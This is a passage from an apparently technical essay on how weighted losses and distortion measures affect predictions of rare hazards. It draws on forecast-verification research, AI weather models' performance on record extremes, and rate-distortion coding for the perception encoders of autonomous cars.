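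| Mornings scored | Always 10% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Icy mornings only | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All mornings | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Anyone who reviewed only the icy mornings would prefer the second forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a similar case, comparing the best possible forecast with a deliberately misguided one that added 2.5 to every value. Over all cases, the misguided forecast had about ten times the mean squared error (6.96 versus 0.67), but on the largest 5% of observations it had the lower error (1.61 versus 2.12). The problem arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When they were predictable enough, the best forecast had the lower error on the extreme cases too.

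*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains the incentive. If nobody checks a forecast unless disaster strikes, false alarms do the forecaster no harm.

Giving the extreme cases extra weight has a milder form of the same effect. If each icy morning counts w times and p is the true probability of ice, the forecast with the lowest average penalty is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and w = 9, the best forecast is 50%. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule that the best forecast distribution is proportional to the true distribution multiplied by the weight.

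World models face this problem because a hazard weight usually depends on what a frame contains. When a model is uncertain whether the next frame will contain a hazard, it minimises its loss by overstating the probability. That can be useful if the model must give a single answer, since it should favour the less harmful mistake. But if a planner applies its own penalties to the overstated probability, the system counts the hazard's importance twice. With w = 9, a planner designed to brake at a hazard probability of 20% would brake at a true probability of 2.7%.

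Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by attaching the weight to a question instead of an outcome. The most common one is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and y is the value that occurs. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The squared term is therefore a Brier score for whether the value will be at most z, and the integral sums these scores over all thresholds. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of people who must act above 40°C. For them, w(z) is 1 above 40°C and 0 below. The score covers every day, including days that reach only 25°C, so a false warning adds to the penalty.

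The honest probability minimises the expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also minimises the weighted sum. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct ranking of the forecasts: 0.018 for the best and 0.575 for the misguided one.

A yes-or-no hazard involves only one question, so weighting that question multiplies the penalties for misses and false alarms by the same factor. The weight gives the hazard more influence relative to the rest of the frame without biasing the stated probability.

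### Evidence from weather models

AI weather models are a well-documented test of how a training loss affects predictions of rare events. They learn from decades of past weather, usually by minimising squared or absolute error, and researchers can compare them with physics-based models, which are not trained with such a loss.

Squared error favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of 0 if right and 200 if wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm for both always has an error of 50. The blurred forecast scores better, but it would never trigger a flood warning set at 8 mm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred.

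In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to separate errors of position from errors of strength. Fine-tuning the model GraphCast on this loss improved the finest detail it could represent from 1,250 km to 160 km. It also improved predictions of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds, without any hazard labels.

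*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model. It used forecasts for one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022, and counted heat, cold and wind that broke the local record for the month. The table converts the paper's miss rates and false-alarm ratios into numbers per 100 actual records. Each cell gives the records caught, then the false alarms.

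| Record | Physics-based | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 53 / 99 | 30 / 30 | 27 / 11 | 18 / 18 |
| Cold | 51 / 43 | 30 / 18 | 35 / 10 | 6 / 4 |
| Wind | 38 / 62 | 9 / 19 | 10 / 6 | 4 / 14 |

All the AI models predicted too few records. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally ranked first. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, Aurora generally ranked first, and the physics-based model ranked last at longer lead times.

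That second score penalizes false alarms more than misses. With a threshold of 40°C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39°C when 41°C occurs, and 3 for forecasting 41°C when 39°C occurs. Biegert and colleagues warn that this may not suit people for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm. A score can therefore reward honest forecasts of the average and still penalize one kind of mistake more than the other.

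They also used a method from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which recalibrates each model's output before scoring it. This made the differences much smaller, although Pangu-Weather generally remained the worst. Squared error seems to have muted the forecasts more than it removed information about extremes. If the forecasting model were an encoder, a better decoder could repair much of this damage.

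Another remedy is to predict the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that produce many alternative forecasts against the record heat of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext2. A statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted about 40% more records than occurred.

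This result covers only heat in a single year. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models generally still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models. But it notes that almost all the tests on records used AI models that were trained to minimize squared error and give a single forecast.

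### What extreme-weighted losses achieve

Some developers put extra weight on extremes during training. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, did this for HRRRCast, a model of storms over the United States. Their weight rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for rare, intense rain and radar echoes, while some short-range systems use weights of up to 800. The weighting improved forecasts of intense storms compared with an unweighted loss. Raising the maximum weight to 5 gave little or no further benefit, and they found that heavier weighting could make the overall distribution of forecasts less realistic. Their reported scores combine misses and false alarms, so the separate effect on each is unknown.

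Neelan (2026), in *Event-Level Probabilistic Prediction of Extreme Rainfall over India Using Physics-Gated Latent Dynamics*, used a training loss that counted errors five times as heavily when rainfall was above the local 95th percentile. For every 100 extremes at individual grid points, a standard network detected 21 and raised about 13 false alarms, while a new design detected 39 and raised about 41. Over larger areas, the standard network detected 27% of the extremes and 2% of its warnings were false, while the new design detected nearly all of them and 22% of its warnings were false. Neelan compared two network designs and did not test one design with and without the weight, so the gain may have little to do with the weight.

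Threshold-weighted scores can also serve as training losses. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) found that adapting the loss for UK wind speed forecasts made the probabilities more reliable for extreme winds but less reliable for ordinary ones. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) describes the same trade-off and tunes the weights to manage it.

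Designers can also base the weights on a physical sign of danger. *Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning* (2026) uses observed lightning to decide where accuracy matters most, and reports better detection of showers and better estimates of extreme rainfall. Lightning works for this because most extreme rain comes from storms that produce it. A driving system would need a similarly reliable sign of a hazard.

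### Whose hazards count

The weather figures show why people can reasonably disagree about weights. Out of every 100 heat records, the physics-based model catches 26 more than Aurora but gives 88 more false alarms. It is the better choice only for someone who considers a miss more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, that threshold is about 2.

Economists describe such choices with a cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If protection costs $10 and prevents a $100 loss, it is worth buying when the probability of harm exceeds 10%. In one analysis that Messori and colleagues review, the physics-based model was more valuable when protection was cheap relative to the loss, and an AI model was more valuable when it was expensive.

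The ratios are often missing. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) looked for existing explicit cost functions for weather-related decisions and found none, so it had to create its own decision tasks, such as a frost-protection task with an adjustable ratio between the penalties for missed and unnecessary protection.

A forecast that states probabilities lets each person apply their own ratio. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single next-day forecast was useful only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while a set of alternative forecasts was useful for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. An encoder that passes on probabilities has the same advantage, but only for details it has enough bits to describe.

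When details compete for bits, someone has to choose between them. Suppose a car's encoder has two bits for two details, the movements of cyclists and the movements of pedestrians, each with variance 1. Cyclists would give their own detail a weight of 16 and the other a weight of 1, and pedestrians would do the reverse. Reverse water-filling gives the following results:

| Weights used | Cyclist error | Pedestrian error | Penalty by cyclists' weights | Penalty by pedestrians' weights |
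|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists' | 0.06 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| Pedestrians' | 1.00 | 0.06 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Average of nine cyclists and one pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 9.7 |

Averaging everyone's weights leaves the smaller group with six times the error of the larger one, even though it may sound fair. Information theory offers no way to determine which row is right. People outside the car have a say in the weights only if a regulator or the manufacturer asks them.

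### Whether harm can be specified at all

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no set of weights or rules can capture harm completely. Let O be whether a situation is harmful and S the specification. Young's central claim is that

I(O; S) < H(O)

The specification always contains too little information about harm to settle every case. Young's example is medical triage, where a system told to "minimize harm" has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Minimising total harm may favour the five, while minimising the worst individual harm favours the one.

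The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on the inference that harm, being external to the specification, must contain information that the specification lacks. That does not follow, because a complete list of the harmful states of a small, closed system would be external to those states and still settle every case. The claim is much more plausible for public roads, where new situations keep arising and people disagree about old ones.

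Even if Young is right, equal weights are no more complete than any other choice. Young's proposed measure of how good a specification is, the ratio I(O; S)/H(O), can be higher for one incomplete specification than for another. In the example with nine background components and one hazard, suppose the hazard's intended weight is 1,000 but the designers guess 20. The intended penalty is 10.45 with equal weights, 3.4 with the guess and 0.85 with the right weight, so a guess that is fifty times too low still gives nearly three quarters of the possible improvement.

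Weighting only the known hazards can also do harm. The weight of 20 raises the water level from 0.050 to 0.057, so an unlisted hazard with a weighted variance of 0.055 would lose the few bits it had. Designers who weight known hazards should therefore also increase the total rate, or test whether the encoder now reproduces other details less accurately.

### Preparing for the worst measure in a class

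If designers do not know the right measure, they can choose a class Γ of plausible ones and minimise the largest penalty that any of them gives. Niesen and colleagues describe this approach from earlier work, in contrast to their own bounds for codes built for a single wrong measure:

min over codes f of max over ρ in Γ of E ρ(X, f(X))

If the class consists of the cyclists' weights and the pedestrians' weights, the solution is the row with equal errors, where both groups have a penalty of 4.3. The encoder would need about 3.1 bits instead of 2 to give both groups a penalty of 2.0, which each could have with its own weights.

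The approach is less helpful when the designers are unsure only about how large a weight should be. If a hazard's weight could be anything from 1 to 1,000, the worst case is always 1,000, so they use the highest number that anyone proposed. In the ten-component example, this raises the error of each background component by 70% at the same rate, an unnecessary increase if the true weight is 1.

For a yes-or-no hazard, minimising the worst case can produce constant false alarms. If the hazard appears in one frame in a thousand and the encoder allocates no bits to it, always answering "hazard" minimises the worst case once the class of weights includes a miss penalty more than 999 times the false-alarm penalty.

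The method also does not identify new hazards. If no distortion measure in the class penalizes omitting an exhaust pipe, the encoder can still omit it. Unlimited weights on every detail would prevent this, but encoding continuous quantities would then require an infinite rate.

### Revealing the measure at run time

Another option is to wait until encoding to choose the measure. Mahmood and Wagner (2021), in *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion*, study a system in which the encoder receives the measure together with the data. The decoder never receives the measure and only looks up the reconstruction that the message points to. One of their motives is that users of the same system may have "discordant notions of distortion". Some prefer a sharp image with invented detail, and others prefer a blurred one without it.

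If there are only m possible measures, the designers can build a codebook for each and send a label saying which one they used. For a block of n symbols, the label takes log₂(m)/n bits per symbol, or about 0.01 bits for 1,000 measures and blocks of 1,000. An infinite range of measures is harder to handle, but Mahmood and Wagner show that for any block length, most differences between measures have no effect, because many measures accept exactly the same reconstructions under their distortion limits. The number of groups of equivalent measures grows only as a power of n, so the label stays short.

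They prove three results for sources with J possible symbols and K possible reconstructions. In each, the extra rate shrinks in proportion to ln(n)/n. The table gives the main term, converted to bits, for three symbols and three reconstructions, such as car, post and pedestrian.

| What the encoder learns at run time | Compared with | Factor on ln(n)/n | Extra bits per symbol, n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
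|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure and any distortion limit | Best code of the same length | J²K² + J − 2 | 0.82 | 0.0016 |
| A measure with a known maximum penalty | Best code of the same length | JK + J | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| The same, under further conditions | Rate-distortion function | K/2 + 1 | 0.025 | 0.00005 |

The first two results hold uniformly over all the sources and measures they cover. The third holds for each source and measure separately, so some may need much longer blocks than others.

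The roadside encoder described earlier used 0.83 to 0.88 bits per object, so the most general guarantee would allow its rate to nearly double with blocks of 1,000 objects. Blocks of a million would make the allowed increase negligible, but they would take too long to collect for use in a car.

The theorems also assume that symbols are independent and come from a finite set. Merhav's *A Universal Random Coding Ensemble for Sample-wise Lossy Compression* (2022) removes the independence assumption. It uses a random codebook that favours reconstructions a standard lossless compressor can encode in few bits. It shows that such a codebook is very likely to work well for an arbitrary distortion measure in the limit of long blocks.

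Computation is a more serious obstacle. In Mahmood and Wagner's third scheme, the encoder searches a shared random list for the first entry that meets the limit. At 0.83 bits per symbol and 1,000 symbols, it would have to search about 2⁸³⁰ entries. A learned codec's encoder could instead search for the code whose decoded image has the smallest penalty under the new measure. Mahmood and Wagner say that an exact search of this kind takes a lot of computation, and they suggest an approximation. Even an exact search could not preserve an object that the decoder never learned to reproduce.

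Choosing the weights at run time suits hazards that people already understand but that matter only at certain times. When a car starts to reverse, for example, the planner could make the encoder give more weight to low objects behind the car. The choice has to come before the system discards the original frame, because new weights cannot restore details that an earlier encoding dropped. It also has to come from a person or program that can identify which details matter at that moment. No one will choose weights to preserve exhaust pipes in the encoding until someone has recognised them as a hazard.

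### Keeping a record that can be encoded again

If people learn only afterwards what mattered, the system needs to keep a more detailed record than the one its planner uses. Engineers can then encode the record again with new weights, label the hazard and retrain the encoder.

Weather forecasting shows the benefit of keeping the original data. To save memory, the developers of HRRRCast first trained it on data thinned from a 3 km grid to a 6 km grid, which distorted the fine detail. The 3 km archive still existed, so Carpenter and colleagues could train a new version on it, and storm forecasts improved markedly at fine scales. However, the archive's analyses of past weather recorded rainfall as zero, so the researchers had to take rainfall from short-range forecasts instead.

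A record that discards anything also has a distortion measure. In the ten-component example, lowering the water level to a tenth of its former value would keep half a bit about the hazard and raise the total from 19.45 bits to 34.9. The encoder would still record nothing about a hazard with a variance of 0.004.

Keeping the raw frames avoids this problem but takes a lot of storage. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second fills about 670 gigabytes an hour. A car could keep only the last 30 seconds, about 5.6 gigabytes, and save them after a collision or hard braking. But it would lose the near misses that didn't trigger a save, including those where the planner failed to react because the encoder had dropped the hazard. Raw frames also show faces and number plates, so the people in them may object to their being kept.

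A record helps later cars more than the car that made it, because that car's planner has already acted on the poorer description. None of the three approaches helps with a pedestrian the camera never captured, or settles whether cyclists or pedestrians should get the scarce bits. They also give no assurance when a car first encounters a hazard that nobody has yet recognised and no measure in the class covers.
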